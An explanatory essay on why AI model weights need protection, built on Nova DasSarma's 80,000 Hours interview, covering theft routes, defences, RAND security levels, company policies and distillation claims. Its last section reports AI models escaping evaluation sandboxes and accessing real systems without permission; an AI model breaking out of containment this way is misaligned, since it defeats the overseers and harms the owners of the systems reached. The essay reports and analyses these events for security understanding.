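# Nova DasSarma on why information security matters for safe AI development

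## The interview and its case for guarding model weights

Nova DasSarma is a systems engineer at Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models. In 2022 she was its lead systems architect, responsible for the security of its computers and for the clusters of chips on which it trains its models. Google Cloud's *Nova DasSarma*, a conference speaker page, lists her as Systems Lead at Anthropic in 2026. She also co-founded Hofvarpnir Studios, a nonprofit that set out to build a computing cluster for academics who study AI safety.

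On 31 March 2022, Nova DasSarma talked about information security with Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. Information security means keeping information confidential, intact and available to the people meant to have it. DasSarma argued that the safety of AI depends in part on it, because a developer who cannot protect a trained model from theft cannot control how it is used. The episode came out on 14 June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Information security*, a reading list. The podcast ran it again in January 2025 as a "classic", under the title 80,000 Hours' *Nova DasSarma on why information security may be critical* (2022). Two months later, 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), a compilation, included four extracts from it.

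### A costly file that is easy to copy

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. To set the weights, the developer's computers train the model by feeding it text, comparing its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this an enormous number of times, on many specialised chips, for weeks or months. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

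When Wiblin asked why Anthropic made security a priority, DasSarma began with the cost of model weights. She called them "an incredibly expensive asset for the size of it" and said a couple of gigabytes might cost millions of dollars to produce.

DasSarma mentioned a code-writing model that Salesforce had released the day before, and said it had 20 billion parameters (the largest version in fact had about 16 billion). If each parameter takes up 2 bytes, a common format at the time, a model of the size she gave fills 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits. A thief with a connection of 1 gigabit per second could copy it in 320 seconds, a little over five minutes.

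Models have grown much larger since. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights, so its size is public. It has 1 trillion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Instruct*, and Moonshot stores them in an 8-bit format, according to the copy of its documentation at FriendliAI. At 1 byte per parameter, the weights take up 1 terabyte and would take about 2.2 hours to copy over the same connection. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot has compressed to roughly half a byte each. The download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, and would take about three and a half hours.

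The figure of "a couple of gigabytes" no longer describes a frontier model, one about as capable as the best of its time. That was low even in 2022, since GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced two years earlier, had 175 billion parameters, or 350 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. 80,000 Hours' introduction to the episode went further, claiming that such models could "run just fine on ordinary laptops", which is true only of small models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for Kimi K3, and 爱范儿 calculated that a hobbyist would need 25 Mac minis with 64 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights.

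The growth in model size does not much weaken her argument about copying, since the copying would still take only a few hours and the file would still fit on a single hard drive. The growth matters more for what happens after the theft. A teenager who stole a model of this size could leak or sell it but could hardly run it at home, while a government or a company with a data centre could run it.

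### Why stolen weights differ from stolen chip designs

In February 2022, a few weeks before the interview, the hacking group Lapsus$ stole internal files from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and claimed to have about a terabyte. Wiblin said an unidentified group had taken a couple of gigabytes, and guessed that the data might have cost billions of dollars to produce. A listener wanted to know what DasSarma thought of the theft.

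DasSarma thought the theft of Nvidia's chip designs was bad for safety on balance, since only a few Nvidia engineers know some of what goes into a good chip. But she doubted that the thieves' customers would get far. A rival could already dissolve the casing of an Nvidia chip in acid and study the circuit under a microscope, and she was almost certain that competitors had done so. The hard part is manufacturing the chips, which takes fabrication plants and people who know how to run them. A buyer of the designs would also need software that works with the chips. AMD, she said, already had comparable hardware, but few people used it for machine learning because it lacked the software. By the time an imitator had all this in place, Nvidia would have moved on to the next generation. Wiblin, who owned Nvidia shares, had noticed that the price did not move on the news.

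A thief can use stolen weights without a factory, as Sella Nevo, who led a study of how to protect weights at the research institute RAND, points out in the 80,000 Hours compilation. By one estimate, OpenAI spent $78 million on computing to train GPT-4, and Google spent nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra. Those sums exclude salaries, data and the many small inventions that make training work. A thief who gets the weights avoids all of this spending and work. The thief may still have to work out some details of the model's architecture and needs some competence in machine learning, but Nevo considers these "fairly small potatoes". Running the model then cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

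Someone with a blueprint still has to build the product, whereas a set of weights is the finished product. This difference seems to me the strongest part of the commercial case, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about where AI is heading. In 2022 the case lacked a precedent. DasSarma could not think of any model that had been stolen, but added that a victim might well have kept the theft quiet.

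### From theft to danger

DasSarma gave the safety argument second in her answer, and only briefly. She said that much AI research is dual use, so protecting code and weights becomes more important as models grow more powerful. Other guests on the podcast have explained the steps she left implicit.

Dual use means that the same ability can serve good and bad ends. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. In 2022 a stolen model could do only modest harm. When Wiblin pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not produced the mass propaganda people feared, DasSarma replied that anyone who wanted to manipulate social media could more easily hire a thousand badly paid workers, who were cheaper and quicker to train than a model. She expected the danger to grow once models could do what cheap labour could not.

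A developer can limit such misuse as long as the model stays on its own servers. Customers send requests through an interface (an API), and the developer can monitor those requests, refuse some and shut out abusers. DasSarma valued OpenAI's interface as a "gatekeeper" for this reason. A thief with the weights bypasses it. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much either, because the thief can retrain it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, says in the 80,000 Hours compilation that whatever a company did to make its model behave well, the new owner can "train that right out".

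Wiblin listed ways the theft of a model might do harm. DasSarma agreed with the list and added ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's data and demand payment. One harm on Wiblin's list was that a model could spread widely before its makers thought it was ready. A developer that finds a dangerous ability while testing a model can delay the release or add safeguards, but it cannot recall copies that others already have.

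The episode's introduction goes well beyond the conversation. In it, 80,000 Hours describes future systems with general abilities that would break into other computers to gain power and avoid shutdown if their goals conflicted with their owners'. It warns that the result could be catastrophic if such systems spread too early, and might be human extinction if they could rapidly improve themselves. It credits DasSarma with the view that nobody should want these models all over the world before tests have shown them to be safe, but the extinction warning is the podcast's own framing. She called the large questions about AI's future somewhat outside her expertise and described her role as infrastructure.

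In DasSarma's view, a forecast of how fast AI will progress affects which models to keep secret far more than whether to bother with security. Some people expect a "takeoff", in which a model becomes able to improve itself and advances rapidly within days or weeks; others expect gradual change over many years. Using terms from nuclear physics, DasSarma called models that would set off a takeoff "supercritical" and those that would not "subcritical". If the difference between them is small, a developer has reason to hide even models that look harmless, since nobody knows what another billion parameters would do. But she thought every developer should defend itself as hard as it can, whether progress is sudden or gradual.

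### Should anyone train a model they cannot protect?

DasSarma agreed with Wiblin that the defences available at the time could not reliably stop a rich and determined attacker. Wiblin inferred that perhaps companies should not train models whose theft would be disastrous.

DasSarma mostly agreed. She said the difficulty of securing such models was "one of the reasons why we wouldn't want to train such models". But capable models are alluring and people would build them anyway, so she preferred to work on the defences. A company that notices an attack in progress can disrupt it and keep the model contained for longer.

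Karnofsky was blunter when Wiblin raised the same objection with him. He said that unless everyone in the world agreed never to train the models, abstaining "doesn't seem like much of a plan". Wiblin then suggested that even if an immense effort raised the cost of stealing a model to a billion dollars, a state could still easily afford it. Karnofsky replied that money isn't the only obstacle, because difficult operations go wrong. A state that has to try several times loses months and risks discovery, and other countries could punish it if they found out. He also rejected the worry that better security would give companies a false sense of safety, since a company full of good security people would at least hear from them that the model was not safe.

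These replies show that security work is worth doing if somebody is going to train dangerous models. They do not show that any particular company should be the one to train them, and it is the company's decision to train that creates the file for a thief to take. (DasSarma had a further argument, about the value of careful people inside the leading companies, which belongs to the dispute over working there.)

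Nick Joseph, who led model training at Anthropic, came closer to answering for the company. Under its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic promises to have safeguards of a certain strength before it moves on to more capable models. Wiblin asked what would happen if the policy required security that nobody knew how to build, while less careful rivals pressed on. Joseph said that Anthropic would not demand zero risk and would probably trade productivity for security, for instance by limiting access to the weights to very few people. He conceded that even this might fail and that the company might be unable to train the model. He saw this as a commercial risk like others, which the policy created on purpose. He hoped that by then the danger would be clear enough to support the case for a general pause.

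Of the three answers, only Joseph's treats not training as something a single company might actually do. It also depends the most on luck. Wiblin concluded that the policy could work only if governments paid for better computer security. Joseph was more optimistic but did not dispute that others would have to act.

### If open models are only months behind

The other objection comes from supporters of open-weight models, whose developers deliberately give away what DasSarma wanted to lock up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes the case for these models with examples such as a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava on a phone with no signal. These users own their tools and need nobody's permission. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter that urged the US government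 not to restrict open weights too early. Within days it had 133 signatories, according to 张's *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (2026), and Anthropic was not among them.

If open models soon match whatever a company is guarding, guarding it helps only until they do. DasSarma's own remark about Nvidia suggests the same, since a thief who takes too long to use what they stole will find that the industry has moved on.

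Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the current lag between open and closed models by taking an open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla puts the typical lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a wider gap in hacking, an ability that matters a good deal here.

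All these figures are counted from a closed model's public release. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief who took an unreleased model would therefore gain more than 93 days. Developers have also had the least time to test unreleased models for dangers.

Karnofsky's answer in the 80,000 Hours compilation is that "months can be a very big deal". He was talking about delays to a theft, but the same reasoning applies here. With very powerful systems, a developer could do a lot in a few months, and may have a better model by the time a thief has the old one. Nevo adds that it matters that a stolen model soon goes out of date if the worry is which country leads, but it matters very little if the worry is that somebody will use the model to do something terrible, because they can still do that after a better one exists.

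Nevo's distinction also shows a limit of guarding weights. If a model could help cause a catastrophe, so could an open model of equal ability released three or six months later, and securing the first model would then no longer protect anyone from that misuse. The delay is useful if people spend it repairing vulnerable software, preparing other defences or persuading the next developer not to publish. On the figures for late 2026, good security can give a company most of the time it needs if it needs a few months to test a model and warn others, but it can't give the world years to adjust unless the developers of open models also hold back.

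## How weights can be stolen and what stops each route

### Who would steal a model

In her 80,000 Hours interview, DasSarma sorted the likely thieves into individuals, criminals and states. Individuals range from teenagers who attack websites with tools they found online to employees with a pass to the building. Some act from conviction. For example, after Russia invaded Ukraine, somebody changed a free software package that many other programs include so that it wiped the hard drives of computers that seemed to be in Russia or Belarus. Criminals want money, and can sell what they steal or lock the owner out and demand a ransom. DasSarma had in mind the group that had just broken into Microsoft and Okta, a company that manages logins for other companies. Foreign intelligence services want what the leading AI companies produce, and she expected their interest to grow as the models improved.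 She added that in some countries there is little separation between the criminals and the state.

DasSarma initially included corporate espionage in her list. Wiblin doubted that a respectable American company such as Microsoft would steal a rival's model, since intellectual property law would make the model awkward to use and the company could buy access or hire the rival's staff instead. DasSarma agreed and focused on the rest of the list.

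### Flaws that nobody has fixed

A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not know about and so has not fixed. DasSarma's example was an attack on iPhones through Apple's messaging service, iMessage. It was a zero-click attack, meaning the victim did not have to open a file or follow a link. She attributed it to a state she would not name. Apple and outside researchers have attributed it to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments.

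The attackers used JBIG2, an old format for compressing scanned pages. It saves space by storing the shape of a character once and reusing it wherever a similar shape appears. A JBIG2 file can also contain instructions for combining pieces of an image. The attackers chained these instructions into logic gates, the yes-or-no operations from which engineers build processors. As a result, software meant only to decompress an image ran a small computer that the attackers had designed, and that computer delivered the rest of the attack.

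The victim could not have prevented the attack by being more careful. The only defences DasSarma could name were having no phones or having phones that can't access anything important. She uses an Android phone herself and treats everything it can access as already compromised.

Short of giving up phones, a company can shrink its attack surface, the points where an attacker could try to get in. Attackers can't exploit flaws in programs that staff don't install. DasSarma strongly recommended ad blockers, because advertising networks let strangers put code on otherwise safe websites and target it at, for example, Mac users in San Francisco. She also wanted companies to give all staff the same kind of laptop and control what runs on it. Then if an employee orders a plush shark online and the seller sends a malicious Word document, it infects only a personal computer, and the attacker still has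 to find a way from there to the work machine. One drawback she did not mention is that a single unknown flaw in the chosen laptop exposes every employee at once.

Installing security updates promptly fixes flaws that the software's maker has already found. Many organisations are slow to do this because an update often changes other things too and may break software that depends on the old version. DasSarma praised the developers of Linux, the free operating system, for adding security fixes to several older versions, so that users can fix a flaw without accepting every other change. But patching can't fix a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and a rich attacker can keep looking until they find one.

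### Getting in through people

DasSarma thinks social engineering, which means getting in by deceiving a person, works more often than any of this. An attacker might befriend someone at a party, use the friendship to get into the building, and plug a USB stick into a computer. The person deceived doesn't need access to the weights. DasSarma said people with a lot of access are often the hardest to fool, so an attacker can start with someone in operations, or with a security guard whose phone is on the office wifi.

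The guard's phone is useful to an attacker if the company trusts its own network and lets any device on it open shared files. Anthropic had no such network. Its systems check a person's identity at every step, wherever that person connects from, an approach Google developed under the name BeyondCorp. An attacker who takes over the guard's account can therefore see only what the guard is allowed to see. DasSarma thought it had helped that Anthropic started during the pandemic, when everybody was working from home and there was no office network to trust.

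All this depends on verifying identity, which passwords do poorly. DasSarma recalled that in the Okta break-in, a spreadsheet contained the password to an account at LastPass, a service for storing passwords. She recommended single sign-on, the kind of service Okta sells, in which employees log in to one service that confirms their identity to all the others. This leaves them fewer passwords to reuse or write down, but anyone who takes over that one login gets access to everything behind it.

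The central login therefore needs something stronger than a password. Many sites also require a six-digit code from the user's phone, but a thief can get around this with a fake login page. When an employee types the password and code into the fake page, the thief's software uses both to log in to the real site while the code is still valid.

A hardware key, a small device that plugs into the computer, prevents this. When an employee registers the key with a site, the key creates a pair of numbers for that site alone. It keeps one secret and gives the other to the site. At each login the site sends a random challenge, the browser adds the address it is actually connected to, and the key signs the two together with its secret number. On a fake page the address is wrong. The key has no secret number for that address, and a signature made for it would fail the check at the real site. The employee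 may be completely fooled and still have nothing useful to give away. (DasSarma advised people to own two keys and keep one somewhere safe, since the usual worry is losing the only one.)

The key protects only the login. Malicious software on the employee's laptop can use the open session afterward, and a key can't stop an employee from stealing the weights.

### Insiders and locked rooms

To reduce the risk of insiders stealing the weights, DasSarma favoured small organisations, background checks and a short list of people with direct access. Software can then look for odd behaviour, and should raise an alarm if somebody opens files from Omaha, Nebraska, when all the staff are in San Francisco.

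An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it before the copying ends. The company would have only minutes to respond with a model of the size DasSarma was discussing in 2022, but hours with Kimi K3, so larger models have helped defenders in this respect. An employee who copies a little each day from their usual desk may never trigger the alarm.

Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a large collection of documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools in 2016. Wiblin nonetheless offered the NSA as an example of an obvious target that, as far as he knew, nobody had penetrated. DasSarma said the agency has staff who inspect the traffic in and out of its networks, and that it hires people who are good at breaking into things. These measures did not stop Snowden, and few companies can match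 them.

Some weights don't need to be readily accessible. While training a model, a developer saves copies of the weights at intermediate stages, called checkpoints, which can pile up on machines that are online. DasSarma recommended encrypting them and moving them to cold storage, an archive that takes hours to return a file. A thief who requests one has to wait, and the request can set off an alarm. Wiblin described a more extreme case, the master keys for the internet's system of website names, which he had heard were in an underground vault with armed guards and several keyholders. DasSarma replied that such keys are very small, and that protecting most other assets this way would be harder. For example, the weights of a model in daily use have to be in the memory of working machines whenever a customer asks a question.

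The American military develops its most sensitive software in guarded rooms whose walls block radio signals. Staff go through a metal detector, leave their own devices outside and take no code home. A company can add an air gap, separating the computers from all outside networks. But programmers in such a room still need manuals and other people's code, so somebody has to bring in copies, and an attacker can get in by tampering with the originals.

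DasSarma's favourite hack, Stuxnet, was a virus that crossed an air gap to sabotage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. The centrifuges were on an isolated network in a guarded building, but by her account the American security services still got the virus onto it, where it altered their speed until they broke. Someone stealing weights would also have to get as much as a terabyte of data out, which is much harder to do unnoticed than getting a virus in, unless an insider carries out a drive.

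### Proving that a program is safe

The iMessage attack succeeded because a program received an input that its developers had not anticipated. Programmers look for such inputs with fuzzers, tools that feed a program vast numbers of strange files to see what makes it crash, but no fuzzer can try every input. With formal verification, a programmer specifies exactly what the program should do, then proves mathematically that it does so for all possible inputs.

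DasSarma described this as proof that a program has no vulnerabilities, which slightly overstates it. The proof covers only what is in the specification, so an attacker can still look for something left out. It also assumes that the hardware behaves as described.

Few large programs have such a proof because the number of cases multiplies. Ten independent yes-or-no choices in a program allow 1,024 combinations, and thirty allow more than a billion. C, the language of much of the Linux kernel, makes proof harder still because it leaves the effect of certain operations undefined, so the programmer first has to show that these never occur. The usual remedy is to divide a program into parts, prove each part correct separately and then reason about how the parts work together. DasSarma said in 2022 that academic labs had verified a few microkernels (the bare core of an operating system, with very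 few functions), but that verification would not become an ordinary tool without major advances in the theory of programming languages.

DasSarma's best design for an AI company keeps most of the system in a secure zone that communicates with the outside through a gatekeeper. This program converts whatever arrives into a simple, fixed form before passing it on, so a malicious image file would never reach the complicated software behind it. Only the gatekeeper needs to be verified, and it is small enough for that to be possible. The design does not help with anything that enters by another path, such as a laptop, a repair or a new employee. DasSarma also did not think anybody was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. "If we were to produce AGI in our kitchen, it would be stolen", she said. If AGI took longer to arrive, companies would have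 time to build their own verified systems.

### What the defences cost

DasSarma repeatedly brought up the drawbacks of these defenses. People in security like to say that "the most secure system is the one that you never turn on". The more attackers a company tries to keep out, the harder it becomes for its own staff to work together and try things quickly.

Staff in a guarded room need their own copy of nearly everything that other programmers download from the internet, and somebody has to check the copies. Routine maintenance can also take months. When DasSarma worked at the National Center for Biotechnology Information, a US government institute, an operating system upgrade broke the component that looked up users. She spent several months trying to fix it and had not succeeded when she left. Wiblin concluded from the theft at Nvidia that a company would have to restrict access to such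 designs so tightly that the disruption would outweigh the benefit of secrecy. DasSarma thought it sensible to assume that somebody will steal information that valuable, and to consider what a thief could do with a model before building it.

Secrecy is a greater burden for an AI company than for most companies, because its researchers need the weights for their experiments. Keeping old checkpoints in cold storage is only a small burden, and hardware keys add a few seconds to each login. But reducing the number of people who can access the current model slows the company's main work. Nick Joseph expected Anthropic to resort to this measure, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to delay it.

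### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without accessing its weights. In distillation, which DasSarma did not discuss, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. If the strong model reveals its reasoning, the copy can learn from that too. Her gatekeeper would let all of this through, because every message is a properly formed question or answer.

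Distilling a model yields less than stealing its weights. A distiller cannot copy an unreleased model and still has to train its own. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that the copies lack the full abilities of the originals but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also wrote that distillation lets the copiers strip out safeguards, which was also a worry about stolen weights.

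On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation a legitimate technique but object that the companies broke the terms of use and got around regional blocks, partly through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and switched automatically to another route when one closed.

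So the accused are established companies. DasSarma and Wiblin had set aside this kind of thief, although they were thinking of American firms and break-ins. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If the agencies are right, open models are only months behind closed ones partly because their developers train them on data from closed models, and securing the weights doesn't prevent that.

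Some details in the advisory don't fit together. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, months after the first versions of V3 and R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later models or updates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away. These discrepancies don't refute the main charge, which American companies had already made with their own figures. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security.

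China rejected the accusation the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to Chan (2026) in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Xinhua's account, the ministry did not address the alleged evasion of blocks, the part the agencies call malicious. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

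The agencies advise American developers to look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance, and to share what they find with cloud providers and one another. Developers need to pool this information because a single account may not stand out. Anthropic's figures of 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. The agencies also suggest giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers, so that the copied data is less useful. The Next Web objects that developers will sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who will then get worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

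## How well AI companies keep thieves out and models in

In 2022 DasSarma thought that a company that built AGI would lose it to thieves, though she could not name a model that had been stolen. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best in the world at the time. The two are Meta's language model LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, which appeared in January 2024. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in. Meta had been sending LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked the other model.

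These leaks are weak evidence about DasSarma's prediction because successful spying stays secret. National security experts told RAND that the public had never heard of the vast majority of the big state attacks they knew about. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic's security team in 2022 and went on to run the nonprofit Palisade Research, says in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that most of the targets in leaked NSA files never appeared in public reports of break-ins. He expects that states have already stolen weights or important secrets from AI companies. He names no case, so it is more useful to compare the companies' defences with what the likely thieves can do.

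### A scale for attackers and defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from government and the leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Some are mundane, such as guessing a password or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others include bribery, blackmail, getting a spy hired, picking up the faint signals that equipment gives off, and sending in soldiers. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 somewhere. One tool for such attacks, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, costs $180.

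RAND then divided attackers into five classes by their resources, each able to do everything the class below it can. For each class, the experts scored each route from 1 (low feasibility) to 5, according to how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company. RAND put the defence against a route into the lowest security level whose attackers could realistically use that route. Each of the five resulting levels includes all the measures of the levels below it.

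| Level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 a year |
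| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL2 mostly means applying ordinary good practice everywhere. It doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 covers them by reducing the number of people who can reach the weights and making the rest work through software that lets them use the weights but not easily copy them. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. At 1 megabyte per second, for example, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days, compared with 2.2 hours over an open connection of 1 gigabit per second.

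The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states, so the scale is least certain for states. RAND thinks it may well have underestimated the threat. It also warns against judging security by the cost of developing an attack from scratch, since a state can cheaply reuse tools it has already built. The theft that Wiblin imagined costing a billion dollars might therefore cost a state far less.

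A thief may also want the knowledge that went into a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's framework to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. It lists 44 routes by which these insights could be stolen and proposes five security levels for protecting them. Limiting outgoing data helps protect weights, which sit in one huge file, but not an insight that may be a few lines of code. An employee can give an insight away in a short conversation or leave it visible on a screen. A company can also let staff use a model without letting them read its weights, but researchers need to know an idea to apply it.

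Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would therefore divide the knowledge into compartments, so that few people know a complete method. At the top two levels, a company might need isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could take years of preparation and government help. DasSarma remarked that the easiest way to beat Nvidia would be to hire its people, and compartments only limit how much each of them can take with them. But a thief who has only the ideas still has to pay to train a model.

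### What the companies promise

Anthropic calls its current standard for protecting weights ASL-3. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's latest risk assessment, the standard is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several new zero-days. Anthropic states that no developer of frontier models, including Anthropic, can yet keep those attackers out. This is close to what DasSarma said four years earlier. Anthropic has commercial reasons to claim the opposite, so its admission is good evidence about its own defences. It is weaker evidence about its rivals' defences, because Anthropic knows less about them.

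The standard has also become narrower. In May 2025, according to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company extended an exclusion for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. ASL-3 therefore covers most of the attackers in RAND's third class, but not all of the insiders.

In February 2026, Anthropic changed the promise Nick Joseph described, which was to pause if the required safeguards were not ready in time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, because otherwise the least careful developers would set the pace.

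Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to pursue ambitious research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers. It includes security at about SL4 only in its recommendations for the whole industry, for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons and models that could automate AI research. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it makes other commitments that depend on what its rivals do. So Joseph's answer to Wiblin still holds if Anthropic is well ahead, but not in the close race that Wiblin was asking about.

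Google DeepMind's position is similar. In April 2026 it raised its standard for models that people could misuse to "Security Level 2+", according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the new policy. This is RAND's SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. SL3 is meant to stop roughly the same people, so the name "2+" may understate the protection. But the policy relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability, according to the same analysis.

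OpenAI's promises are harder to place on RAND's scale because they depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that a model called Astra was the company's first to reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards for such a model while it is still in development. That timing makes sense because a thief who stole Astra before its release could use it to break into other companies, including other AI developers.

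In his February 2024 talk, Ladish guessed that most AI companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. By their published standards, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still at about that point more than two years later. The companies had made progress before the talk. Ladish recalls that in 2022 he and one colleague, both part time, were Anthropic's whole security team, and by 2024 the team had a few dozen people.

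Ladish thinks the problem can be solved because it needs no new science. But he thinks companies need SL5, and he cites RAND's suggestion that the research for it might take five years. He guesses that it would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent this much would fall behind one that didn't, so he doubts that commercial incentives alone will lead any company to reach SL5. Anthropic gives much the same reason for no longer committing itself alone.

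Companies can still do a lot below that level. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company decided in April 2026 that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. By early summer most teams had met the goals it set for them. Fewer people and programs now have standing access to the systems that contain weights, and the computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default. DasSarma had warned that security slows a company down, and this effort did slow Anthropic somewhat.

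Critics of Anthropic argue that its security can be no better than that of its cloud providers, because the weights run on their machines. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, where Chinese spies broke into the less secure companies working on the aircraft and used that access to reach the others. One reply is that ASL-3 also covers a partner's employees who have physical access to the machines but no permission to access the weights. That helps against an ordinary technician, but ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, presumably including those at partners.

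Anthropic says its weights will become harder to protect, partly because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security is uneven. Its controls include requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting where cloud storage may be located. Outsiders can't judge how well these work, because Anthropic has blacked out its caveats about six of the ten controls it lists.

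People have already gained unauthorized access to models through an AI company's partners, though not to the weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to its models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release because of its hacking ability. They had this access for about two weeks before Anthropic found out. Anthropic then cut it off within 90 minutes, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

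### Models that reach real systems

DasSarma also worried about what a model might do by itself. To check whether a model can program, developers have to run the code it writes, and they should do so in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the code can reach. In 2022 she complained that people often ran HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, in sandboxes that were not secure enough. (She described HumanEval as part of the training loop for Salesforce's model, but it is a test.) She did not want a new model "running arbitrary code with access to the network". She thought containing a model was much like containing an untrusted person inside the company.

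In the summer of 2026, AI models escaped from their tests and got into real systems. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed sandbox during an evaluation through a previously unknown flaw. The escape led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Anthropic said this disclosure prompted it to review its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had accessed real computer systems without permission. It had disclosed a fourth by early September.

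Anthropic gave a different cause for the July cases, in which its models did not have to escape from anything. An outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models' instructions said they had no internet access. Anthropic had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking to let the testers measure the models' full ability. The blogger Zvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that Anthropic did not notice until it heard about the events at OpenAI. Three break-ins in that many runs is about one in 47,000, so a developer who tried a model a few hundred times before trusting it would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

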